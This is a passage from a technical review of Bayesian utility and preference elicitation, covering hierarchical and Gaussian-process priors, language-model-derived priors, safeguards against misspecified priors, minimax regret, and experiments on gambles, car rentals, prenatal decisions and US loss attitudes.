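Toubia and colleagues used a two-stage hierarchical prior. In the first stage, each person's three parameters come from a Gaussian with mean vector m and covariance matrix D, truncated so that ρ and α stay between 0.05 and 2 and λ between 0 and 10. The second stage puts a flat prior on m and an inverse Wishart prior, a standard choice for covariance matrices, on D. The logit response model allows for mistakes and uses the same consistency parameter μ for everyone.

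The analyst then estimates everything together from all the participants' answers. Each person's estimates shrink towards m, and D determines by how much. If people seem alike from their answers, D is small and the shrinkage is strong. In the patient example, the analyst had to know the population's mean and standard deviation in advance, but here the analyst estimates them from the data. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses a two-stage prior for the same reason, to avoid bias from badly chosen settings.

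The covariance matrix also lets an answer about one parameter update the estimates of the others. In the estimates of Toubia and colleagues, ρ and λ had a correlation of −0.67. If the prior has the same correlation and spread, learning that someone's ρ is one standard deviation above average lowers the expected λ by about 0.46. The prior in the prenatal elicitation tests couldn't do this because it treated the utilities as independent.

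Toubia and colleagues tested the method with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone first stated how much they would pay for each of eight gambles, such as a 5% chance of winning $500 and a 95% chance of losing $10. One group then answered 16 questions that an algorithm chose based on their earlier answers. The other group completed three fixed lists with 35 pairs of gambles in total, marking where on each list their preference switched. Toubia and colleagues estimated each person's parameters from the second task and used them to predict the eight stated prices.

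They excluded people who had offered nothing for a gamble with only winning outcomes, or more for a gamble than the most it could pay. This left 125 people in the adaptive group and 128 in the other.

| | Adaptive questions, hierarchical prior | Fixed lists, no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each person's mean absolute error | $8.40 | $12.83 |
| Median of each person's root mean squared error | $11.60 | $15.21 |
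| Mean loss parameter λ | 1.68 | 4.64 |
| Standard deviation of λ across people | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Median time for the task | 2.78 minutes | 2.83 minutes |

The adaptive method reduced the median absolute error by about a third in the same time. It also produced far fewer extreme estimates of λ, as expected from shrinkage.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the prior. The groups answered different questions, and the fixed lists gave each person's parameters directly from three switching points, without shrinkage or any allowance for mistakes. In a parallel experiment in the same paper, on choices between earlier and later payments, Toubia and colleagues used hierarchical estimation for both groups, and the prediction errors were almost identical, at $17.31 and $17.43. This is consistent with shrinkage having produced much of the gain on gambles. But the fixed questionnaire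 in that experiment had 75 choices and the adaptive one had 20, which may also explain why the fixed one did as well.

The learned prior did not affect which questions people saw, because the hierarchical estimates came only after everyone had finished. The algorithm chose questions using a fixed, nearly flat prior, centred on average values from earlier studies with a variance of 100 for each parameter. An adviser who must make a recommendation at the end of each interview would need to learn m and D beforehand. Toubia and colleagues suggest setting the prior from a small pilot survey or published results.

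An extension lets the group mean depend on characteristics such as age and gender. Each person's estimate then shrinks towards the mean for similar people instead of the mean for everyone. This reduces the error that shrinkage causes for people with unusual preferences, as long as those preferences are related to the recorded characteristics.

### Gaussian processes shared between people

Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, developed this idea of similarity between people without assuming a parametric utility function. They put a single Gaussian process over the utilities of all people for all items. For a person with features t and an item with features x, the covariance is a product:

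Cov[f(t, x), f(t′, x′)] = κ_person(t, t′) × κ_item(x, x′)

If two people have a similarity of 0.8 and two items a similarity of 0.5, the covariance between the first person's utility for one item and the second person's utility for the other is 0.4. One person's answer therefore changes the estimates for everyone, but most for similar people and similar items.

The analyst can use earlier people's answers to learn which features make people similar. Bonilla and colleagues gave each feature of a person or item a setting for how quickly similarity falls as that feature differs, and chose the settings that made the earlier answers most probable. They tested the method on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people in Japan, describing each person by features such as age, gender and region. For each test, they learned the settings from only 50 people and then questioned new ones.

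The recommendations were significantly better with the learned settings than with default ones. They were also better than those of an earlier method that used no information from other people, even after only a few questions. The comparison with default settings isolates the benefit of learning the prior more cleanly than the experiment on gambles does, because both versions used the same model and chose questions in the same way.

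Sushi involves no gambles, but the model extends to them easily. An expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian. The analyst could therefore replace items with outcomes and compute the distribution of any gamble's expected utility. The analyst would still have to put different people's utilities on a common scale, which the Gaussian process doesn't do by itself.

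Abbasnejad (2017), in *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, grouped people into communities. Everyone in a community shares one utility function, which has its own Gaussian process prior. The method assigns each person to a community with a probability that depends on the community's size and on how well its utility function fits the person's answers. It always leaves some probability of starting a new community, so the number of communities isn't fixed in advance, and an atypical person's estimated utility function need not shrink towards that of any existing community.

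In an artificial population of 60 people and four communities, the method recovered all four. It found eight communities in the sushi data and seven among 60 people who had compared cars. These communities did not improve the predictions on real data:

| Data | Correct predictions, one shared process | Correct predictions, communities |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 95.2% | 100% |
| Sushi | 62.1% | 62.0% |
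| Cars | 64.0% | 64.2% |

The real-data figures varied by about five to nine percentage points between runs, which could have hidden a modest advantage either way. The clear benefit of communities was speed, with predictions about 23 times as fast on the sushi data and nine times as fast on the car data. Distinct types seem convenient for describing a population, but neither these results nor the 51 prenatal interviews establish that people really fall into them.

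### Decision makers without a population

All these methods require that other people have already faced a comparable problem. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, object that such people often don't exist. A company manager with a particular decision to make is unlikely to have a distribution of other managers' utilities.

Their alternative doesn't use a prior. Like Chajewska and Koller, they write the utility function as a sum of smaller functions that can share attributes. They work through these functions in order, asking for the probability at which the manager is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble. The questions are fairly simple because most attributes stay the same within each one, and the decomposition makes many questions unnecessary. But the manager has to name exact probabilities, which people find difficult, and has to supply every part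 of the function. Without a distribution over utilities, the analyst can't calculate when a few answers are enough to make the decision.

An analyst who wants to keep a prior can base it on other people's general attitudes to risk. Even if no one else has faced the manager's decision, many experiments have estimated parameters like ρ. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) measured how well such published estimates predict the choices of new people. She built priors from a meta-analysis and applied them, without fitting them to the participants, to an existing experiment on the value of simple gambles. For each theory, she compared parameters drawn from the prior with parameters fitted to the data.

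The draws kept 85% of the fitted theory's predictive power for expected utility, 66% for prospect theory, and only 3% for disappointment aversion, in which outcomes that fall short of expectations count for more. A prior from the literature can therefore predict nearly as well as fitting, but how well it predicts depends heavily on the theory. Each percentage is relative to that theory's own best fit, so the higher figure for expected utility doesn't mean that it predicted better than prospect theory.

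Einsiedler's other results are less encouraging for elicitation. When she used the priors to describe how people differ, expected utility couldn't reproduce the spread among the participants. A prior that is too narrow pulls estimates for unusual people too far toward the average. The priors also suited losses less well than gains, and a manager may have to consider large losses. Someone deciding on behalf of a company also may not have the same attitude to risk as a participant in an experiment.

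Language models are a more recent source of priors. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) give a model a description of the decision and ask for quantities such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into the mean of a Gaussian prior and update that prior by Bayes' rule as the person makes choices. On seven datasets about transport, cars, consumer goods and credit cards, this prior improved predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformed prior before any of the person's choices had been observed.

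They also compared the language model's prior with hierarchical priors that they had fitted to surveys of different sizes. When scored on the probabilities assigned to people's choices, the language model's prior did about as well as one fitted to between 6 and 40 people. When scored on the share of correct predictions, it did no better than one fitted to about six people on every dataset but one. A company that can question a few dozen comparable managers would therefore probably do better with a survey, although none of these tests involved gambles.

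On most of the datasets, the language model did almost as well without information about the individual. It mainly contributed a reasonable estimate of what people in general want, which may not fit an unusual manager. It also underestimated its uncertainty, giving ranges so narrow that Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold. They set the width of the prior themselves instead of relying on the model's ranges.

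*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from earlier people's complete profiles how preferences tend to go together, and uses these patterns to infer what a new person hasn't yet revealed. This could reduce the number of questions, but someone has to collect the complete profiles first.

An analyst who doubts that a population is relevant can also use it with a wider prior. In the example of the two treatments, suppose that the earlier patients came from another country, and the analyst thinks the local mean could differ from 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the prior rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the weight on a single answer rises from 0.20 to 0.56. If the patient at 0.45 answers 0.45, the estimate is now 0.58, and the analyst recommends B after one question instead of five. If the local patients are just like the earlier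 ones, the typical error after one answer is 0.12, compared with 0.09 with the original prior and 0.20 with no prior.

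## How can a wrong prior mislead, and what guards against it?

A misspecified prior gives little or no probability to the person's true utilities. It can permanently rule them out, end the interview before they are found, or lead to the wrong questions. A long interview corrects some of these problems, but Bayesian elicitation aims to keep interviews short, so analysts also need other safeguards.

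### Utilities with zero probability

Bayes' rule multiplies a utility function's prior probability by the probability of the person's answer under that function. A function with a prior probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the person answers.

Suppose that treatment B now has an expected utility of 0.5, and the analyst's prior for u(s) is uniform between 0.6 and 1, so the analyst recommends A. But the patient's true u(s) is 0.3, which makes B better for them by 0.2. If the analyst asks a standard gamble question at l = 0.5, the patient says no. Under an error-free response model, no utility function in the prior allows that answer, so updating the prior would require dividing zero by zero.

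With a 3% error rate, the update can be computed, but the posterior is identical to the prior because a "no" has the same probability, 0.03, at every value between 0.6 and 1. A hundred more noes would not change it. Under the logit model, the posterior would concentrate near 0.6, but the recommendation would still be A.

The analyst can notice the problem by checking the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is how probable the answers were under the prior. Under this prior, five noes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 40 million, which is a good reason to reconsider it.

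A prior can easily assign zero probability to some utility functions by accident. A prior restricted to risk-averse functions excludes all others, and a prior over the exponent of a power function excludes every utility function of another shape. After each answer, an error-free response model also assigns zero probability to every function that contradicts that answer.

### Stopping too early

A prior can include the truth and still prevent the analyst from finding it. Suppose the prior for u(s) is Gaussian with mean m = 0.7 and standard deviation σ, and B is still worth 0.5. The analyst starts by recommending A, which is a mistake only if u(s) is below 0.5. The expected utility loss is

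Loss = σ · [φ(z) − z · Φ(−z)], with z = (m − 0.5)/σ

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution. (This ignores the small part of the bell curve that lies outside 0 to 1.)

With σ = 0.05, the threshold of 0.5 is four standard deviations below the mean, and the expected loss from recommending A is about 0.0000004. Any realistic tolerance is larger than that, so under the stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues, the analyst recommends A without asking anything. If the patient's u(s) is really 0.3, they lose 0.2, about half a million times the expected loss. With σ = 0.2, the expected loss is about 0.017, so an analyst with a tolerance of 0.01 would ask a question.

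With a 3% error rate, just four "no" answers at l = 0.5 would have brought the overconfident analyst's posterior mean below 0.5, even from the narrow prior. But the analyst uses that prior to decide whether it needs checking, and so never asks even the first of those questions.

### Asking in the wrong place

Some analysts want to measure u(s) itself, so they set each question's threshold at the median of the current distribution. With the narrow prior, the first threshold is 0.70. The patient, whose u(s) is 0.3, says no, and if the analyst assumes error-free answers, the next thresholds are 0.67, 0.64 and 0.62. The patient keeps saying no, and the threshold first falls below 0.5 on the fifteenth question. An analyst with a uniform prior would have started at 0.5 and known after one answer which treatment was better.

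Choosing questions by their EVOI avoids this problem when only one utility is unknown, because the analyst's first question, if they asked one, would be at 0.5. With many outcomes, a wrong prior can still lead the analyst to spend the interview on outcomes whose utilities hardly matter.

### When the answers overwhelm the prior

To see when answers can correct a prior, compare two candidate utility functions, u and v. After a series of answers,

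log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [Pr(rᵢ | qᵢ, u) / Pr(rᵢ | qᵢ, v)]

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the evidence from the answers can grow with each one. The answers eventually outweigh a wrong prior if that prior gives the true utility function some probability, the questions distinguish that function from the alternatives, and the response model is correct.

A few answers can outweigh a strong prior. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against u(s) being below 0.5. With a 3% error rate, each "no" at l = 0.5 multiplies the odds that u(s) is below 0.5 by 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Two such answers multiply them by about 1,045, which is just enough to make u(s) more likely to be below 0.5 than not. With a 12% error rate, it takes four.

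That calculation assumes the mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 1.5% of patients misread the question and give the wrong answer however often they hear it. Repeating the question can then never shift the odds by more than a factor of about 66 (0.985/0.015), so no number of noes can overturn odds of 1,000 to 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will believe that two answers are enough. Rewording the question, or measuring the same utility with a different gamble, is more useful than repeating the question.

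A wrong response model can also make the analyst confident of the wrong utilities. Hines (2011) showed in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* that standard gamble questions can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when people distort probabilities in the way prospect theory describes. For example, under the distortion function π from the experiment by Toubia and colleagues, with α = 0.6, a person whose u(s) is 0.8 is indifferent at a threshold of about 0.92, because they treat a 92% chance as if it were 80%. If the response model ignores this distortion, more answers make the analyst surer that u(s) is about 0.92.

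A wrong prior misleads mainly because a short interview leaves out many outcomes. If the prior treats utilities as independent, as in the prenatal problem, a wrong mean for any omitted outcome stays wrong.

### Leaving room for surprise

The simplest guard against a wrong prior is to keep most of the probability on the narrow Gaussian and spread the rest evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect for the patient at 0.3 if the patient answers correctly, with a tolerance of 0.01, a 3% error rate and questions at l = 0.5.

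| Prior for u(s) | Expected loss at the start | Questions asked | Recommendation | Patient's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.0000004 | 0 | A | 0.2 |
| The same, with 5% spread evenly | 0.006 | 0 | A | 0.2 |
| The same, with 10% spread evenly | 0.0125 | 2 | B | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.017 | 2 | B | 0 |

Spreading 5% of the prior probability evenly removes the zeros but doesn't prevent early stopping. The evenly spread part has an expected loss of 0.125, so its share must be at least 8% before the total expected loss exceeds the tolerance. An analyst who spreads a small share this way should therefore check that it is large enough to trigger a question.

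For a typical patient near 0.7, the protection from the 10% mixture usually adds only one question, because a "yes" reduces the expected loss to about 0.0004 and the interview ends. If such a patient says no by mistake, the recommendation switches to B, but the expected loss is then 0.075, so the analyst asks again before acting on it.

### Sets of priors

An analyst may not know how to distribute prior probability over the possible utility functions. Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of plausible ones and examines the range of results they produce. If every prior in the set supports the same recommendation, the analyst doesn't need to choose among them.

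One common set contains every prior of the form (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q, where P is the analyst's original prior and Q can be any distribution. If P is the narrow Gaussian, the lowest possible mean of u(s) is 0.7 × (1 − ε). This stays above 0.5 as long as ε is below about 29%, so the recommendation of A looks secure.

The decision to stop is much more sensitive to the prior than the recommendation is. If Q puts all its probability on u(s) = 0, the expected loss is about 0.5 × ε, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 once ε is above 2%. A small change in the prior can undermine the case for asking no questions even when the recommendation would survive a large one, so an analyst should test both.

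With ε = 10%, the analyst asks at l = 0.5. After a "yes", the expected loss is only 0.002 even under the worst prior in the set, so the analyst can stop. After a "no", the posterior mean ranges from 0.15 to 0.73, depending on Q. The recommended treatment then still depends on which prior the analyst assumes, so another question is worthwhile.

The result depends on which priors the analyst includes. A narrow set can leave out the truth, just as a single prior can. With a very wide set, a short interview may not produce any conclusion that holds under every prior.

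### Questions that hold up under several priors

Analysts can also use a set of priors to choose questions. Go and Isaac (2022) illustrate this in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* with two blood tests. Test A has almost no false negatives but a 50% chance of a false positive. Test B has an 18.4% chance of each error. If the doctor thinks the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have the same expected information gain, about 0.22 nats. Expected information gain is the average distance between the distributions before and after the result, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

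If the true chance is 30%, test A provides 0.16 nats of information and test B provides 0.18. If it is 70%, test A provides 0.21 and test B still provides 0.18. A doctor who wants to maximize the least information the test could provide over that range should choose test B.

For the general problem, Go and Isaac consider every prior within a KL divergence of ε from the original and look for the question with the highest worst-case information gain. The exact worst case is hard to compute, so they approximate it by

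max over λ > 0 of { −λε − λ · log E[exp(−D(u)/λ)] }

where D(u) measures how far the answer probabilities for someone with utilities u lie from the average answer probabilities. Ordinary expected information gain is the mean of D(u) under the prior. The robust version gives more weight to the utility functions for which the question would reveal least. Its error is at most ε.

The method adds little computation, because the analyst already samples utility functions from the prior and estimates D(u) for each in the ordinary calculation. The only extra step is to solve a problem with one unknown, λ. The method also helps when the sample is small, because a small sample distorts the information gain in much the same way as a slightly wrong prior does.

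Go and Isaac's method offers little protection against a prior that is confidently wrong. With ε = 0.1, no distribution in the set around the narrow Gaussian has a mean below 0.678. A Gaussian of the same width centred on the patient's true value of 0.3 lies far outside the set, at a KL divergence of 32 from the original. The set also excludes any prior that gives probability to something the original ruled out. Go and Isaac treat the response model as certain, and they measure information rather than the quality of the decision. The method therefore suits an analyst whose prior is roughly right and who wants a choice of question that doesn't depend on the prior's details.

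### Minimax regret

Minimax regret dispenses with the prior when choosing a decision. The analyst keeps only the set C of utility functions that are compatible with the answers so far. The regret of a decision d for a person with utilities u is the shortfall from that person's best decision:

R(d, u) = max over d′ of EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)

The maximum regret of d is the largest value of R(d, u) over all u in C. The analyst recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret and stops eliciting when that maximum is low enough.

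Suppose earlier answers show that u(s) is between 0.2 and 0.9, and B is worth 0.5. The patient could lose at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if the analyst recommends A and at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if the analyst recommends B, so the analyst recommends A. If the patient then says yes at l = 0.4, u(s) is between 0.4 and 0.9, and the most they could lose with A falls to 0.1. If they say no, u(s) is below 0.4, and B is certainly the better choice. Because this method uses only the ends of the range, the analyst would initially recommend A even if nearly all patients with such answers had a u(s) close to 0.3.

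*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) argues that good priors over utility functions are hard to construct, while upper and lower bounds are much easier to obtain. It also calls a good average "cold comfort" to a person who receives a recommendation that turns out badly. In procurement, for instance, clients wanted a guarantee that they were not missing large savings, even if the odds of that were low.

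A Bayesian would object to minimax regret on the grounds that the adviser can always form some opinion about which utilities are plausible, and that ignoring it is too cautious. Under minimax regret, an option that nobody chooses can also change the ranking of the others. In the table, two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, are still possible.

| Decision | Expected utility under u₁ | Expected utility under u₂ | Maximum regret if only X and Y are available | Maximum regret if Z is also available |
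|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.00 | 0.60 | – | 0.50 |

Without Z, the analyst recommends X. Adding Z switches the recommendation to Y, even though Z has the highest maximum regret of the three. An analyst who averages over a fixed distribution never switches between X and Y when Z is added, because each decision's average doesn't depend on the other options.

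### How well minimax regret works in simulations

In 2003, Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared several ways of choosing standard gamble questions. For each possible question, they calculated the minimax regret that would remain after a yes and after a no. They then chose the question with the best result according to one of three rules:

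- **Worst case:** use the less helpful of the two answers.
- **Plain average:** weight the two answers equally.
- **Expected improvement:** weight each answer by its probability under a uniform prior.

The test problem was an auction of three goods, with 27 possible combinations of bids and eight outcomes. With 40 simulated people, the worst-case rule always stalled within five questions, because every remaining question had at least one answer that would have brought no improvement. At that point the guarantee averaged 0.8 and the true regret averaged 0.3. The plain-average rule often chose thresholds at the edge of the known range, where the answer was already certain, and its guarantee was still 0.18 after 40 questions.

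Expected improvement worked far better. The guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The true regret, which the analyst can't see, fell below 0.1 within five questions and was close to zero within 20. The rule also did best in an auction with four goods, and it easily beat random questions in a flight-booking problem with 64 outcomes.

Expected improvement uses a prior again, but only to choose the questions. If the prior is wrong, the interview may take longer, but the guaranteed bound on regret remains valid. Wang and Boutilier tested this on the flight problem by drawing people's utilities from a sharply peaked Gaussian. When they chose questions using a rough approximation of that distribution, the true regret reached zero within four questions in every run. With a uniform prior, both the bound and the true regret also fell quickly. This was a mild test,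 because the uniform prior was only too vague, and they did not try one that was confident and wrong.

Boutilier and colleagues worked on larger problems, choosing a rental car or a house, in which the utility function is a sum of smaller functions. Their simplest strategy is to ask about the utility with the widest remaining range, which halves that range. With 150 unknown utilities, as in the car problem, guaranteeing an eightfold reduction in the initial bound on regret could take 450 questions.

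A more selective strategy did much better. Each question is about the most uncertain utility that contributes to either the current recommendation or the alternative that could make the person regret it most. The maximum regret fell from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% in 80 questions for cars, and from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions for houses. These are long interviews for choosing a car, but Boutilier and colleagues consider them reasonable when the stakes are high.

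### The price of the guarantee

Planning for the worst case can mean asking many unnecessary questions. Hines simulated 500 people with power utility functions, each facing ten random decisions with 20 possible outcomes, and compared the worst-case guarantee on regret with the true regret before asking any questions.

| | Minimax regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about the ranking of outcomes | 0.451 | 0.052 |
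| Assuming that more is better | 0.123 | 0.008 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the recommendations in the bottom row were already good enough on average, but an analyst who relied on the guarantee would have kept asking questions. The table also shows that requiring utility to rise with the amount, a safe assumption, improved both the guarantee and the decisions.

The guarantee also depends on error-free answers, an assumption in all these experiments. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 46% in 20 questions and 91% in 80. Not every mistake changes the recommendation, but each one permanently rules out the person's true utilities, which is also the worst effect a wrong prior can have.

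In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) study choices between items with several criteria, where the weights on the criteria are unknown. They compare candidate sets of weights without a prior, by counting how many of the person's answers would have to be mistakes if each set were correct. They keep the candidates with the fewest mistakes, plus any within a chosen margin, and continue asking questions until the same item is best under all of them.

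As answers accumulate, a wrong candidate contradicts more of them than the true weights do. If the two disagree on ten questions and the error rate is 10%, the candidate will contradict eight more answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The analyst doesn't need to know the error rate, but the calculation again assumes that errors are independent.

The method is close to Bayesian updating. With a flat prior and a fixed error rate below 50%, a candidate's posterior probability depends only on its number of mistakes, so both methods rank the candidates in the same order. But Escamocher and colleagues check whether the plausible candidates agree instead of averaging over them, so they don't have to decide how much each one should count.

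### Between a prior and the worst case

*Efficiently Eliciting Preferences from a Group of Users* (Hines and Larson, 2011) examines how to question many people. Hines's thesis offers two compromises for an analyst who sees them one after another.

One method learns from earlier interviews how large the regret is likely to be:

1. Find the earlier people whose known utility ranges lie within those of the current person.
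2. For each pair of decisions, calculate the largest regret that each of those people could have had, and find the share of people below each level of regret.
3. Reduce those shares by a margin for sampling error, √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of people and α is the accepted chance that the margin is too small.
4. Read off the level of regret that a chosen share of people, such as 70%, stay below.

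With α = 0.3, the margin is 0.31 for ten people and 0.07 for 200, so the method needs a large pool of similar people. In simulations with 500 electricity customers and a tolerance of 0.01, it reduced the average interview from 75 questions to 49, or from 35 to 26 when Hines assumed that more is better. These settings allowed the bound to fail about half the time, but it never failed, so even this method was more conservative than necessary. When Hines lowered the permitted chance of failure to 10%, the reduction disappeared.

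Asking early customers more questions reduced the number that later customers needed. Hines asked each of the first 400 people at least 75 questions and again allowed the bound to fail half the time. The last 100 people needed fewer than one question each on average. This approach makes sense for a company with many similar customers, provided the early ones are willing to answer that many questions.

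The other method starts with several hypotheses about how utilities vary in the population. The analyst calculates a bound on regret under each hypothesis and uses the highest, without assigning them probabilities. If the true distribution is among the hypotheses, the bound still holds, though the false ones can make the interview longer. Hines tested this on 200 simulated people, again with a tolerance of 0.01.

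| What the analyst assumes | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (minimax regret) | 42.0 |
| More is better (minimax regret) | 22.7 |
| The true distribution | 2.4 |
| The true distribution or one of three false ones | 26.0 |

Knowing the true distribution saved nearly 40 questions per person compared with plain minimax regret. When Hines hid the true distribution among three false ones, this advantage shrank, and simply assuming that people prefer more to less worked slightly better than using the four distributions.

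The analyst can drop a hypothesis when it predicts regrets that differ too much from those of earlier people. This requires detailed answers, so Hines asked each person the maximum of 100 questions until the hypothesis failed. A hypothesis of completely random utilities failed after five people, and dropping it reduced the average interview from about 24 questions to 7.4. Another hypothesis, which differed from the truth only by a little random noise, failed only after 158 of the 200 people, and the average rose from 12.9 questions to 80.

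If the true distribution isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds. Hines suggests adding other families of utility functions, questioning an initial group thoroughly to find out which families fit, or falling back on minimax regret.

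## How much has the prior mattered in experiments?

In experiments with gambles, the prior has mattered most for the first recommendation and for estimates based on a few answers. It seems to matter less for the choice of questions. But few of these experiments tested a prior severely. An experimenter has to try two priors on the same people to measure what an informative prior adds, and needs people whose utilities don't fit the prior to measure the harm from a wrong one.

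### Three priors in a car-rental problem

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) simulates customers who want to rent a car. The problem has 26 attributes, which allow about 62 billion combinations. Each customer's utility function is a sum of 13 smaller functions, with 378 parameters in total. The analyst asks standard gamble questions about a few attributes at a time, and the customers answer without error.

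The experiment used three kinds of prior for the parameters:

- a uniform distribution from 0 to 1
- a random mixture of five uniform distributions
- an approximation to a Gaussian, cut off at 0 and 1, with a mean chosen at random.

For each kind, Braziunas and Boutilier drew 30 utility functions from the prior and asked each simulated customer 100 questions. They chose questions by EVOI until it reached zero, after 20 to 30 questions on average, and chose the rest at random.

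Before any questions were asked, the recommended car fell about 13% short of the best achievable utility under the uniform prior and a little over 2% short under the Gaussian. Choosing questions by EVOI at least halved the initial error within 50 questions under all three priors. Random questions reduced it by at most 20%, even after 100 questions.

Each analyst faced customers drawn from their own prior, so the two starting errors belong to different populations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a good prior is worth more than 50 questions, even though 50 questions only halved the other analyst's 13% error, leaving it at three times the Gaussian analyst's starting error.

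In the two-treatment example, treatment B is again worth 0.6. Suppose u(s) is uniform from 0 to 1 in one population and Gaussian with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in another. The table gives the average loss per patient if the analyst asks no questions.

| Analyst's prior | Patients spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Patients clustered around 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (recommends B) | 0.080 | 0.153 |
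| Gaussian (recommends A) | 0.180 | 0.003 |

An experiment that always matches the population to the prior produces only the 0.080 and 0.003 figures. The right informative prior improves the result by 0.150 per patient (last column), and a wrong one worsens it by 0.100 (middle column). The car-rental experiment measured neither effect.

The size of the gap is also a little puzzling. Braziunas and Boutilier give the Gaussian a variance of 0.3. Cutting off such a wide curve at 0 and 1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.27, only slightly below the uniform distribution's 0.29. Unless the 0.3 is a misprint, nearly all of the advantage must come from the differing means, which the analyst can use to predict what each customer is likely to prefer before asking any questions.

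### Fifty-one real utility functions

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on the recorded utilities of the 51 women in the prenatal database. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the women into five groups, estimating a prior from four and testing it on the fifth. They repeated the test for every possible age of the mother, using the same 51 utility functions each time.

This was a fairer test than the car-rental one because the women's utilities were not drawn from the prior and could differ from it in any way that real people's do. The prior was certainly too simple, since it treated the utilities as independent Gaussians and 51 women were too few to estimate correlations.

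The table shows the results for two tolerances. Ranges are across mothers' ages.

| | Looser tolerance | Stricter tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average actual loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The average losses are small, but the largest loss under the looser tolerance is more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The analyst stopped in that case because the expected loss looked acceptable. This is the early stopping described in the previous section, and it happened with a real person's utilities and a prior estimated from similar women.

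On average, the prior erred in the safer direction. The analyst usually predicted a higher loss than the actual one, so most interviews ran longer than necessary.

Treating the utilities as independent may be one reason. When an analyst compares two decisions, anything that raises all the utilities equally cancels out. Suppose the utilities of two outcomes each have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 if they are independent, but only 0.20 if their correlation is 0.5. If women's utilities for similar outcomes tend to rise and fall together, an independent prior exaggerates how much the choice between decisions matters to them.

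The results don't show how much the prior contributed, because Chajewska and colleagues did not repeat the interviews with a uniform prior. They compared their method with an earlier one that classified women by their utilities. The new method needed far fewer questions for a similar loss, or achieved a much lower loss under the stricter tolerance. But the two methods also differed in how they chose questions, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the prior.

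The test also assumed error-free answers. The thresholds were on average 0.21 away from the woman's own point of indifference, which makes this assumption more realistic, because people find questions easier when they are further from that point. Real interviews would still have produced some mistakes.

### A flat prior and 2,000 adults

The most informative case is *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019), which studied attitudes to risk in a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. It used DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), which measures these attitudes with a few adaptive questions.

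Each participant made ten choices for real money. Some were between a sure gain and a 50–50 gamble that paid either a larger gain or nothing. Others were between nothing and a 50–50 gamble with a gain and a loss. The model uses a power utility function with extra weight on losses:

u(x) = x^ρ for gains, and u(x) = −λ · (−x)^ρ for losses

People are loss-averse if their λ is above 1 and loss-tolerant if it is below 1. A loss-tolerant person may accept a gamble that loses money on average. The response model is the logit, with a separate consistency parameter μ for each person. DOSE selects each question to provide the most information about the parameters, since the survey is meant to measure preferences rather than recommend a decision.

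Every participant started with the same uniform prior:

| Parameter | Range | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parameter ρ | 0.2 to 1.7 | 0.95 |
| Loss parameter λ | 0 to 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Consistency parameter μ | 0 to 8 | 4 |

Chapman and colleagues chose the ranges to cover individual estimates from earlier laboratory experiments. Those experiments generally found that most people are loss-averse, with a median λ between 1.5 and 2.5. But among the US adults, the median was 0.99, and 52% were loss-tolerant. When 369 students at the University of Pittsburgh took almost the same survey, their median was 1.84, and only 10% were loss-tolerant.

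### Could the prior have produced the low median?

Ten answers are few for estimating three parameters, so the prior could affect the estimates of λ, but it pulls them up, towards loss aversion. Each estimate is a posterior mean, so if a participant's answers are uninformative, their estimate is close to the prior mean of 2.3. The prior also gives loss tolerance (λ < 1) a probability of only 22% (1/4.6).

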